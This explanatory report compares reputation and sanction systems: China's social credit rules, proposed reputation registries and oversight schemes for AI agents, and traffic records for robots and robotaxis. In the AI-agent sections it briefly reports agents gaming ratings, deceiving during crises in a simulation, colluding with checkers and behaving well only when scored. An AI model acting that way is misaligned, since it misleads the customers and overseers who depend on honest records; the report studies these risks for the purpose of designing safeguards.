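An earlier scheme, begun in 2010 in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, fared worse. It also gave each resident 1,000 points, 530 of which depended on a category that included theft, traffic offences, family planning and spreading rumours. State media compared the scheme to the "Good Citizen" cards that Japan issued during its wartime occupation of China. The county dropped the grades, and four years later an official admitted that the scheme's use and effect had been much narrower than expected. MERICS found that by 2022 the cities had ended schemes that steered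 behaviour beyond what the law requires, or had made them voluntary.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The central government had started to limit the whole system, not just the points schemes, in December 2020, when the State Council's general office issued *Guiding Opinions on Further Improving the System of Constraints on Dishonesty*. The document called for penalties in proportion to the offence and warned against abuse of the lists.

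The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the current guidelines, *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, in March 2025. The guidelines allow local governments to assess individuals, but only as a guide to rewards. They forbid the use of private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any sanction that takes away a right or adds a duty must now rest on a law or regulation. A party or government policy document is not enough, though it can still authorise a new blacklist.

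The same guidelines also call for new blacklists in the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. Government bodies that break contracts are to get a bad record and lose access to some public funds. Courts are to follow stricter procedures before they list a judgment defaulter.

Alongside the 2025 catalogue, the NDRC and the People's Bank published a list of 14 types of sanction in three groups. The first takes away rights or adds duties, for example by banning a firm from a market or a person from leaving the country. The second consists of administrative measures, such as more frequent inspections or exclusion from government grants. The third covers steps that private organisations take, such as stricter lending by banks. New editions replaced both documents in 2026 and kept 14 types of sanction and 13 categories of record, as GMT8 Press reported in *National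 Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

Rules on "credit repair", meaning the early removal of a bad record, took effect on 1 April 2026. The NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* (2026) sort offences into three tiers. The national website, Credit China, does not normally publish minor offences, such as those punished with a warning or a small fine. It publishes general offences for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. After the minimum period, an offender can apply for removal if it has corrected the offence and met all its obligations. Agencies must normally answer within ten working days. An applicant that submits false documents gets a new record, which stays public for three years and cannot be removed early. The website does not normally publish individuals' bad records.

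Under these rules, a Chinese firm can shorten the life of its bad record by correcting the fault, which gives it a reason to act early. The forgetting factor in the beta reputation system instead makes every report fade at the same rate. A score-keeper for AI agents could copy the Chinese approach by removing a record sooner if the operator shows that it has fixed the instructions that caused the wrong orders.

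The central bank has also hidden some accurate records. Late payments normally stay on a personal credit report for five years, as He Jueyuan explains in *Central Bank Announces One-Off Credit Repair Policy*. In December 2025 the People's Bank of China decided to stop displaying late payments of up to ¥10,000 each from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The bank wanted to help people recover from the effects of the pandemic, but lenders can no longer distinguish these borrowers from people who always paid on time.

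The newest plans mainly target companies. *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the State Council will set unified rules for evaluating firms, partly to help small ones borrow. A national law on social credit has been in preparation since at least 2020, but it had not been enacted as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

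### Evidence on compliance, approval and abuse

Nobody has shown convincingly that the system as a whole made people or firms more honest. The official figures are counts, which don't show what the system caused. According to the Chinese authorities, by the end of 2018 the defaulter list had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, and about 3.5 million listed debtors had paid their debts. Some of those debtors would have paid anyway. During the same years, courts also gained electronic access to debtors' bank accounts, which makes it easier to collect debts even without a blacklist.

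A better test would compare listed debtors with similar unlisted ones, or courts that began listing at different times. Even that would only measure the payment of debts, not whether the threat of a listing leads people to keep more of their contracts, which is the effect the government hopes for. MERICS found that the sanctions affected only a small number of people and companies, and that the state relies on heavy publicity to deter the rest.

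The evidence from Rongcheng is weaker still. Kuo considers the scheme clearly effective because of its official honours, including first place among 383 county-level cities in the national credit-monitoring rankings since 2018. But these rankings come from the government that promotes such schemes, so they are little evidence that residents behave better.

Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that about 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Mac Síthigh and Siems doubt that respondents felt free to answer openly. Respondents may also have been thinking of commercial scores such as Sesame Credit, which brought them benefits like renting a bicycle without a deposit, and approving of those would not imply approving of blacklists.

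The evidence of abuse consists of individual cases. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Some state schools refused places to children whose parents were on the defaulter list, although the restriction applies to private schools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine or refused to have their temperature taken. These cases show that officials can quickly put the lists to new uses, but not how often they do so.

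### The case for the system and the case against it

Defenders of the system point to the weakness of Chinese courts. A merchant who wins a judgment gains nothing if the debtor ignores it, and in the past a serious offender could move to another province and reoffend. Tracing hidden assets is slow and expensive, whereas a court can publish a debtor's name at almost no cost. Supporters in the Chinese press add that credit records help poor but honest people get loans that banks would otherwise refuse.

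Defenders can also argue that joint sanctions are less new than they sound. Peng Chun, a Chinese legal scholar whose work Kuo summarises, analysed 41 of the national agreements between agencies. The agreements listed 226 kinds of punishable conduct, of which 214 were already illegal and the other 12 were breaches of contract. About 91% of the penalties restated existing law.

Critics have their strongest legal argument against the other 9%. In these cases, agencies used documents that rank below legislation to create new burdens, such as requiring a clean record for a permit. The 2025 guidelines seem designed to stop this, since they require a basis in law for any loss of rights. Whether local agencies comply will depend largely on whether anyone can challenge them.

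Critics also object to punishment that goes beyond the offence. A parent's unpaid timber bill seems to have little to do with a child's school, and the European Union's ban on social scoring is aimed at this kind of spillover. A defender would answer that the restriction stops debtors from spending money they owe to somebody else. That is a fair defence of restrictions on private school fees and expensive holidays, but it doesn't justify state schools turning children away.

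The rules are also vague. Under some agreements local authorities set their own thresholds, so the same conduct can lead to blacklisting in one place but not another. The city of Ningbo added media criticism to the grounds that can contribute to an environmental blacklisting. A scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, whom Mac Síthigh and Siems cite, wants social credit to cover only breaches of legal and contractual duties, not moral ones.

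Mistakes get little review. People have a right to advance notice of a blacklisting and in principle can go to court, but in 2019 Mac Síthigh and Siems knew of no court challenge to the system. Under the 2026 repair rules, the agency that made a record also decides objections to it. If a company appeals against a fine, the record normally stays public until the appeal is over. The law firm CMS notes in *Corporate Reputation in China* that anyone in the world can look up these records for free, so a company can lose business over a wrong entry long before anyone corrects it.

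The philosopher Wessel Reijers raises a different objection, which would apply even if every record were accurate. He argues that acting for a score is not civic virtue. A person with civic virtue gives blood because others need it, not to earn points for a cheaper bus fare. One reply is that people often form good habits through rewards and keep them after the rewards stop. Rongcheng would have been a good place to test this, because it raised the points for blood donation in 2019 and later abolished them, so a researcher could compare donations before and after.

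### What carries over to machines

Mac Síthigh and Siems compare rating systems on eight features, grading each by how interventionist it is. The table gives their grades for four kinds of system, with the features reworded so that "high" always means more control over the people rated.

| Feature | Credit ratings | Online platforms | China's national blacklists | City points schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
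| State writes the rules | Low | Low | High | High |
| People cannot opt out | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Broad purpose | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Reliance on one number | Medium | Medium/high | Low | High |
| Rigid use of the result | Medium/high | High | High | Medium |
| Secret formula | Medium | Low/medium | Low | High |
| State enforces the result | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Little outside oversight | Low | Medium | High | Low |

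The grades date from 2019, and some fit certain cities better than others. Shanghai's voluntary app had a secret formula, while Rongcheng published its list of points. The table is still useful because it separates features that people tend to lump together. The national blacklists use no score or secret formula, yet they are harsher than an Uber rating because the state enforces them and few outsiders can check them.

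Mac Síthigh and Siems argue that neither the light nor the heavy version of each feature is better in itself. People can game a published formula, but nobody can hold a score-keeper to account for a secret one. A single score leaves out much of what matters, but several scores can give people conflicting incentives. These trade-offs also apply to the purchasing agent and the delivery robot, as does the need for someone independent to hear complaints, since a wrong entry could ruin a small operator as easily as a small shop.

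However, their comparison concerns people. Objections about privacy and public shaming matter less for software, but they apply fully when a self-employed person operates a single agent, because the agent's record is then effectively a record of that person's business.

Operators of any size could still be punished disproportionately. If a city barred a robot fleet from streets because its operator had paid a tax bill late, it would be applying the principle of "restrictions everywhere" to conduct unrelated to pavement safety. Restricting the fleet because its robots repeatedly blocked kerb ramps would address a pavement safety problem directly.

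China's lists work because every person and company has one lasting number, and because ticket sellers and government offices check it. This is China's greatest practical advantage, and it is hard to reproduce for AI agents, which usually lack both a lasting identifier and a common gatekeeper. China extends a company's penalty to the people responsible, which suggests a partial remedy. If the purchasing agent's misconduct also went on the record of the operator and its directors, they could not escape it by closing one company and opening another.

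Reijers's objection applies only partly to AI agents. The engineering firm needs its purchasing agent to order the right bolts, not to be virtuous. But an agent that behaves well only for the sake of its score has no reason to behave well on orders that nobody rates.

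## How proposed reputation systems would constrain AI agents

AI agents lack the lasting identifiers and shared gatekeepers that make China's lists work, so designers of reputation systems for them must decide who issues the identifiers, who writes the records and who acts on them. Proposals so far range from an open ledger that leaves every decision to the customer to a small state-like system in which a human panel can freeze an agent.

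### ERC-8004, an open ledger of ratings

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording the identity and conduct of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first version in *ERC-8004*, and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September it ran on more than twenty networks, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*

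Its Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the agent's owner holds in a digital wallet and can sell. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description of its services and the web addresses where other software can reach it.

The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Anyone with an account on the network can rate an agent, except the accounts that own or manage it. Each rating contains the agent's number, the rater's account, a figure, and up to two tags identifying what the figure measures. The rater can add a link to a longer report and a digital fingerprint that lets readers detect later changes to it. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, so an agent's owner could show that it refunded the customer.

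The figure can measure almost anything. Examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include 87 out of 100 for quality, 99.77% for time online, 560 milliseconds for response time and −3.2% for investment returns. Raters can also leave out the tags, and software reading the entry then can't determine what the figure measures. In one of the earliest entries, which appears in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), agent 14645 received an untagged 84 and a one-line comment that its feedback was helpful.

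Earlier drafts let customers rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them to. That blocked ratings from strangers, but an agent could have withheld permission from a customer it expected to complain. The live version dropped the requirement, which makes both honest complaints and fake ratings easier. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, flagged between 59% and 91% of raters on three networks as part of coordinated groups.

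The Validation Registry would hold the results of independent checks. An agent's owner would submit a piece of work to a checker, and the checker would return a score from 0 to 100. The checker might repeat the task after putting up a stake, a deposit it forfeits if it lies. It might also rely on secure hardware that shows which program ran, or on a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. The developers have withdrawn this registry for rework, and the official system on live networks does not include it. The registry would also let the agent's owner choose the checker, much as a company chooses its auditor, and its technical checks could not establish physical facts such as the grade of bolt in a box.

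By 13 May 2026, owners had registered more than 170,000 agents on the three networks that Xiong and colleagues studied, and raters had left more than 150,000 ratings. Most of these agents exist only on paper. Depending on the network, between 3% and 15% had a valid registration file that listed at least one working service. Registered agents also rarely rate each other, according to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

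### Why ERC-8004 has no official score

The contract that runs the Reputation Registry can average the ratings from a chosen list of raters, but that average has no official standing. In the forum discussion *ERC-8004*, one of the proposers said that people will always combine ratings rather than rely on a single one, giving more weight to raters they respect, and that this is hard to do on a blockchain. A commenter called a single score "dangerous" because it would encourage monopoly. Another argued that trust always runs from one party to another and depends on the task, so no single score can be right for everybody.

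Outside services therefore compute their own scores. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* comes from a company that sells access to blockchain data. On networks without the Validation Registry, its score is

0.588 × average rating + 0.235 × variety of raters + 0.177 × ratings not withdrawn

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 100. Variety is the number of different raters as a percentage of the number of ratings. The average includes only ratings between 0 and 100 that have a tag on Quicknode's list, such as "quality" or "uptime". This excludes most figures in dollars or milliseconds. A new agent scores 0, and Quicknode advises users to ignore the score of any agent with fewer than five ratings.

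The table applies the formula to four invented records for the purchasing agent.

| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| 40 ratings averaging 90, each from a different customer | 94 |
| 40 ratings averaging 90, from 20 customers | 82 |
| The same, plus a supplier's complaint under a tag that is not on the list | 83 |
| 40 ratings of exactly 100, each from a different customer | 56 |

Under Quicknode's formula, an agent can lose 12 points when customers come back, because repeat ratings may come from a few accomplices. A supplier's complaint about a cancelled order can raise the agent's score by a point, because the formula counts the supplier as a new rater but doesn't take into account what the supplier wrote. An agent with perfect ratings can do worst of all, because the formula cuts the average to a quarter of its value when 20 or more ratings are nearly identical, as fake ones often are.

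Quicknode publishes the formula, so an operator that loses work through one of these rules can at least find out why. Customers can also switch to another service. But if most customers use the same service, its formula effectively becomes the official score, which the forum's critics wanted to avoid.

### What a bad ERC-8004 record costs an agent

ERC-8004 itself imposes no penalty on a badly rated agent, so a bad record matters only when a customer looks it up and acts on it.

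Suppose the engineering firm uses its own software to hire a purchasing agent. Following the steps Singh describes, the software searches the Identity Registry for agents that buy machine parts, then reads their files and checks their ratings, perhaps counting only those from other manufacturers. It agrees on the job with one agent and pays through x402, a protocol for payments over ordinary web connections. When the bolts arrive, it posts a rating with the payment receipt attached. Suppliers can rate the agent too, for example after it cancels an order. The receipt makes a rating more credible because it shows that money changed hands, though it doesn't show whether the bolts were right.

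Other developers have proposed making payment depend on the result. *ERC-8183* (2026), a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues, has the customer deposit the payment in advance and an evaluator decide whether the agent has earned it. The firm could name an engineer who measures the bolts. If the engineer rejects them, the firm gets its money back, and the decision can go on the agent's ERC-8004 record. The record would then contain better evidence than customer opinion, but a £60 order can't pay for much of an engineer's time.

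AgentBond, which its developers describe later in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, requires an agent to put up a stake before it starts a job. If the agent fails, the customer receives the stake as compensation. Two out of three reviewers can settle a dispute after comparing the request with the result. AgentBond computes its own score for the agent from completed jobs, lost stakes and disputes. An operator could fake a good score by hiring its own agent through a second account, although the developers say faking is impossible because every item is a recorded transaction. AgentBond was running on a test network, where the money has no value.

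### Graduated authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, focuses more on what an agent may do once a customer has hired it. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a threshold that each customer sets privately for each kind of task. The same history might qualify the purchasing agent to buy bolts for a conveyor belt but not for an aircraft.

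The history could come from several sources. One is a permanent ledger of finished tasks that records the customer's verdict and whether the agent met its deadline and kept to its limits. An agent could inflate this record by accepting only easy work. A second source is signed credentials for particular skills, issued by other agents or an industry body, which would be harder to inflate this way. A third is how the agent worked, including how clearly it explained its reasoning and whether it followed safety rules. The researchers note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what goes on inside it, so a score for clear explanations may partly reward agents for sounding sensible.

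A customer then ties an agent's permissions to its record. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent whose score is above a threshold can hold a standing permission. For high-stakes work, the agent gets permission for one task at a time, and a person may have to approve each one. An agent that hires another agent can pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system cancels its active permissions and those of every agent further down the hiring chain.

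In a hypothetical example, the firm first caps the purchasing agent's orders at £200 each and has an employee approve every one. After fifty correct orders, the firm raises the cap to £2,000 and has the employee check only orders from new suppliers. The purchasing agent then hires a shipping agent and lets it book one delivery. That same morning, three other customers report bolts of the wrong grade. The purchasing agent's score falls, and the payment system blocks both agents until someone investigates.

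A cap limits the loss on any single order, even if the operator doesn't care about its reputation.

The risk grows as the cap rises. If the operator earns a commission of 2%, stealing one payment brings in as much as fifty honest orders of the same size. Leaving aside legal penalties, the firm should raise the cap only if the operator can expect well over fifty more orders at the new level. Graduated authority raises both what the operator could steal and what it would lose by cheating, which Gatta and colleagues call reputational capital.

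The proposal also has conflicting requirements for how quickly reputation should change. The researchers want to dampen changes so that one failure doesn't set off a wave of cancelled contracts, but the automatic block relies on a sudden fall in the score. They partly solve this with a second trigger, software that checks directly for suspicious behaviour. A block that reacts quickly to ratings also gives rivals a reason to plant bad ones.

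Sometimes the customer is at fault. If the engineering firm tells the agent to cancel after the supplier has cut the steel, the supplier will probably blame the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that auditors separate an agent's own failures from harmful instructions, and that agents question or refuse such instructions. An auditor would need to see what the firm told the agent, and the firm may not want to show it.

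*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a framework and leaves the thresholds to customers. OmniClaw, another project from the ERC-8004 forum thread, has released a payment tool that implements part of the idea. The owner sets spending limits, a maximum rate of spending, a list of permitted recipients and an emergency stop. The agent can't override these rules because it never holds the keys to the money. The owner, rather than the agent's score, determines its limits. OmniClaw uses ERC-8004 records to help decide which unfamiliar agents belong on the list of recipients, so the records restrict the agents seeking payment.

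### AgentCity and rating by institutions

In an open market, anyone who wants a better score can try to influence the people who produce it. In response, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which institutions control the score and power is divided as it might be in a constitution. Agents vote on how to split a project into tasks, software enforces the resulting contracts, and people judge misconduct and set the scoring rules, which the agents can't change.

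Customers do not rate the agents. The system checks each finished task and gives it a performance score S. Where the right output is always identical, software compares digital fingerprints. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and the system compares their answers. People decide contested cases. A fixed formula then updates the agent's reputation:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × S

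λ sets how quickly old results fade, like the forgetting factor in the beta system. Every agent starts at 0.5. If λ is 0.9, an agent with a reputation of 0.80 that fails a task completely falls to 0.72. The formula leaves out an agent's wealth and sales, so getting rich doesn't by itself raise its reputation.

Economic success still helps indirectly. Reputation affects who wins work, and an agent that wins more tasks has more chances to raise its reputation. The system ranks bids by

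0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget)

where fit measures how well the agent's skills match the task. Suppose two agents fit a task perfectly. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids 90% of the budget and scores 0.58. A newcomer at 0.5 has to bid less than 30% of the budget to beat it. Ruan and Zhang add a limit on how concentrated the work can become, but with 15 agents it would still allow one of them to win up to about 63% of tasks.

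Reputation also affects an agent's pay, which ranges from 25% below the standard payment for a task at the lowest reputation to 25% above it at the highest. A common treasury covers the bonuses, insurance and other costs. The researchers estimate that under the default settings the treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the fees or the payments.

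When an agent commits serious misconduct, its human owner is penalized. Every agent must have an owner on record, and any agent or tool it creates inherits the same owner. A panel of at least five people can freeze the agent and take the owner's stake. The theory is that owners who lose money will correct their agents. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner who is willing to pay can keep misbehaving until the panel acts, and that nothing protects the system if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

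*AgentCity* proposes an experiment to test whether owners correct their agents. It would run 200 simulated agents for 200 rounds, with 15% of them hostile from the start. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 more hostile agents and remove 20 with high reputations. If owners do correct their agents, penalties should be common at first and rarer later. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a failure, but they had not yet chosen the main language model when they wrote the paper. The simulated judges also follow fixed rules, so the experiment can't show how consistently real people would decide.

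*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) extends the idea to an economy with more than sixty specialised institutions, including rating agencies. Ruan argues that reputation means little without institutions to enforce it, because hostile agents will learn to game any signal. The evidence is a simulated economy, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises although nobody had rewarded them for it. This shows that agents may deceive when institutions are weak, but researchers would have to rerun the simulation with the institutions in place to show that they would have prevented the deception.

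Ruan wants to keep overseers separate from the agents they oversee, which is sensible but may not be enough for rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rated mortgage bonds were separate companies from the banks that issued them, but the banks paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. An agency that rates purchasing agents would face the same pressure if the agents' operators paid its fees. Ruan's paper illustrates the design with a worked example about international payments and does not report a working economy.

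### AgentReputation and separate records for separate work

*AgentReputation*, by three researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work an agent does. Each entry on a card records the task, the result, how the result was checked and how strong that kind of check is. An automated test counts for less than a review by an expert who tries to break the result. Software called a policy engine reads the relevant card and applies the marketplace's rules to decide whether an agent may take a job, what data it may see, how large a stake it must put up and how much checking its work needs.

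The researchers give an example with two agents competing to check a financial program that holds $10 million for security flaws.

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging tasks | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
| Security checks | 10 | 30, with 85% success |
| How someone verified the security checks | Automated scanner | Expert review |

A system with a single score would probably choose α, which has far more experience overall. The policy engine excludes the debugging work and ranks β higher. It could still consider α, but only with a larger stake. Choosing β seems right, although its record is short. Under the beta formula, its 30 security checks give a score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so its true success rate could plausibly be 70%.

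The design depends on how the marketplace compares kinds of evidence. The researchers rank methods of checking from weak to strong, but the system weights each entry by its strength, so it also requires a number for how many automated scans are worth one expert review. The researchers list this as an open problem, along with how to admit new agents and how to stop agents from colluding with the people or software that check them. AgentReputation is a concept, and the example is not based on a working version.

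### A credit record for AI systems without owners

Ruan and Zhang would require every agent to have a human owner, whereas P.A. Lopez of the AI Rights Institute considers AI systems that nobody owns. Lopez argues that a system that depends on customers and computing providers will protect its reputation with them, and therefore proposes a credit record for AI systems. The institute is building a registry of these records, so it has a stake in the proposal.

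If an AI system has no operator to answer for its conduct, the record would have to belong to the system itself. Its customers and the companies that rent it computers are the obvious ones to rate it, much as lenders report on borrowers. A company that saw a bad record could demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with the system. Refusal by a company that rents out computers could be a much harsher sanction than a lost order, because the system needs those computers to run.

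The argument fails for a system that doesn't need future business. One that exists to finish a single task, or has already paid for a year of computing power, has little to lose. So does one that can rent computers under another name or run on stolen ones. A system that does want to keep running has reason to protect its score, but this gives it reason to treat people well only if they can report bad treatment.

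Lopez's proposal could still be useful if some systems' standing doesn't affect their behavior, because computing companies could use the registry to avoid those systems. But the victims of an ownerless system would still have no owner to sue.

### Where the designs disagree

The table compares the main designs on who would impose the consequences of a bad record and who would bear them.

| Design | Scores | Who imposes the consequences | Who bears them | Status |
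|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | No official score | Each customer | Whoever holds the agent's token | Two of three registries live |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Public record, private thresholds | Each customer, partly by automatic rules | The agent, through its permissions | Described |
| AgentCity | One per agent | Fixed formulas and a human panel | The human owner | Designed, with an experiment planned |
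| *AgentReputation* | One per kind of work | The marketplace's policy engine | The agent and its stake | Described |
| Lopez's credit record | A credit record for each system | Computing companies and customers | The AI system | Registry under construction |

Designers disagree about how many scores an agent should have. Under ERC-8004, an agent with a long record on one network starts with no record on the next. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would fix this by giving each agent one identity and one combined score across all networks. The records could also be linked without combining the scores. If an engineering firm cares about bolt grades and a supplier cares about cancelled orders, neither can learn what it needs from an average of the two.

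Automatic enforcement favours a single score, however. The draft standard *ERC-8259* would give each agent a score from 0 to 1,000 and place a gate in front of other programs on the blockchain. Such a gate is simplest to build with one number and one cut-off. If a program used six numbers, somebody would have to decide in advance how to combine them, whereas a person can weigh them and read the comments.

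Designers also disagree about privacy. ERC-8004 publishes every rating along with the rater's account, so a competitor might be able to work out which suppliers the purchasing agent uses. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* argues that for some businesses this network of contacts is the trade secret. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an agent prove, for example, that its score is above 80 without revealing anything else. The firm would not learn whether the score was 81 or 99, or whether the complaints concerned late deliveries or stolen money. Such a proof may be enough for a £60 order, but the firm should want to see the complaints before it trusts an agent with £20,000.

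Supporters of markets and supporters of institutions disagree about whom to trust to produce scores. The ERC-8004 proposers expect competing services to produce good scores because customers can leave a bad one. This works only if customers can recognize a bad service, and a firm that buys bolts twice a year may never find out that its scoring service is poor. Ruan and Zhang rely on fixed rules and a panel, which protects such a firm better as long as the panel is honest and competent. A marketplace could combine the two approaches by letting services compete to provide scores while an independent body checks samples of their work and hears appeals.

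Finally, the designs attach the record to different things. In ERC-8004, it follows a token, which an owner can sell to a stranger. AgentCity imposes the heaviest penalties on the human owner, who can't escape them by building another agent. Lopez's registry could attach a record only to the AI system. For the purchasing agent, AgentCity's approach is the most promising for deterrence because the penalty reaches the agent's operator. However, somebody must verify who the operator is, which an open registry that gives a token to any account does not do.

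## How reputation would work for robots and vehicles

A robot's body partly solves the identity problem that software agents have. A delivery robot costs thousands of pounds, so its operator can't discard it as easily as an account. The maker can stamp a serial number on the chassis, and the operator can paint a large number on the side for pedestrians to quote when they complain. But the robot's behaviour depends largely on its software, which the operator can replace overnight while the number stays the same. The same update usually goes to every robot in the fleet, so they may all share a fault.

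General reputation scores for robots, which would follow a machine from one job to the next, are mostly untried. The closest working systems record traffic violations or rate human drivers, and most of the others are pilot projects or laboratory experiments.

### Machine, software version, fleet or operator

Suppose an operator runs 200 delivery robots in a city, each making 20 trips a day. Robot 17 has a worn brake. All 200 run release 8.2 of the software, which sometimes makes them wait on kerb ramps. The city could record reputation at any of four levels.

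| Record kept for | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine | Robot 17's worn brake | A software fault that is rare on any one robot |
| Each software version | The ramp fault in release 8.2 | The worn brake, and faults that return in later releases |
| The fleet | How often pedestrians in this city have trouble | Whether a machine or a release is to blame |
| The operator | Slow repairs, and faults that recur across releases and cities | Which robot to take off the street today |

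Rare faults show up much sooner in a fleet's record than in a single robot's. If release 8.2 causes a serious incident once in 10,000 trips, then on average the fleet will have one every two and a half days, but a single robot will have one only every 500 days. A city that kept a separate file on each of the 200 robots would find each record nearly clean.

The city should compare fleets by complaints per thousand trips, because a fleet that makes ten times as many trips will attract about ten times as many complaints at the same standard of conduct. It should also log each incident under all four headings, so that it can repair robot 17, withdraw release 8.2 or restrict the operator, depending on where the incidents cluster. To do this, it needs to know which release each robot was running, and usually only the operator has that information.

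The operator may also be hard to identify. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, expects that one company may develop a driving system, another install it and a third buy the vehicles. A penalty on the buyer would then affect the developer only through lost sales or a contract.

### California's notices of noncompliance

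California records a driverless car's traffic violations against its manufacturer. When a human driver runs a red light, the violation goes on that person's licence. Driverless cars have no such person, so police in San Bruno who stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025 could not write a ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is the party that can correct the car's behaviour.

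According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an apparent violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming and leave the notice in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car seemed to put people at risk. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit or have it restricted. The DMV therefore relies on the company to hand over evidence against itself, and would need the police's own records to discover that a notice was missing.

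The notices carry no fine. According to Popular Science, they add up on the company's record and influence whether it keeps its permit, somewhat like points on a driving licence. The permits already grant authority in stages. Under the rules summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to operate commercially.

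It is unclear how much the notices have mattered so far. The biggest sanction since July came after two incidents on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes the second incident but does not mention a notice for it. On 11 November, the DMV barred all driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. Its stated reasons, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, were the incidents, not any notices.

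The ban is still the best real example of a fleet-wide record. Four cars misbehaved, and the whole fleet lost freeway access. If the DMV had kept a separate record for each car, it could have removed those four and left thousands of others with the same driving system on the freeway.

Keeping a separate record for each software version would also have failed. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and, as CBS News reports, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the software fault. It returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Under a version-based system, the corrected software would have started with a new record. The DMV considered the November incidents together with those in May, and noted that the later ones happened after Waymo took corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction,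 a condition that resembles China's rules on credit repair.

Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo and its supporters also say that its cars crash less often than human drivers, and Popular Science notes that recent research supports this in certain cases. If that holds on freeways, a ban could do harm by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. To judge this, the regulator needs to compare the fleet's failures with how often human drivers enter construction zones over the same number of miles.

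Losing access probably puts more pressure on a large operator than small fines do. Without freeways, many of Waymo's trips take longer and compete less well with Uber, and the company responded to the ban by pausing freeway driving in its other US markets. Parking fines seem to have had less effect. Maxwell reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. The fleet grew meanwhile, so these totals don't show that each car parked worse, but there is no sign in them that the fines solved the problem. One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets, which looks more like many cars following the same bad rule about where to stop than hundreds of separate mistakes.

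A California law will penalise robotaxi companies whose cars obstruct emergency services for more than 30 minutes, but only from July 2028, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla used a score to decide which human drivers could have access to a machine. From September 2021, owners who had bought its Full Self-Driving software could ask for an early version that steered and braked in city traffic under their supervision. Tesla then rated their own driving from 0 to 100. The car's sensors measured five things:

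- W: forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles
- B: the percentage of braking that was hard
- T: the percentage of turning that was aggressive
- F: the percentage of time spent following too closely
- D: 1 if Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had shut off because the driver ignored its warnings, and 0 otherwise

Tesla published the formula that turned these into a predicted number of collisions per million miles, P, and then into a score. With rounded figures, it was:

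P = 0.683 × 1.014^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.001^F × 1.318^D

score = 115.4 − 22.5 × P

A driver with zero on every factor had a P of 0.683 and a score of 100. If 1% of that driver's braking was hard, the score fell to 98, and at 5% it fell to 87. In October 2021 Tesla gave the software first to about 1,000 owners with a perfect 100, so a little hard braking could keep a driver out of the first group. Tesla later lowered the threshold, and in November 2022 it opened the software to every buyer in North America.

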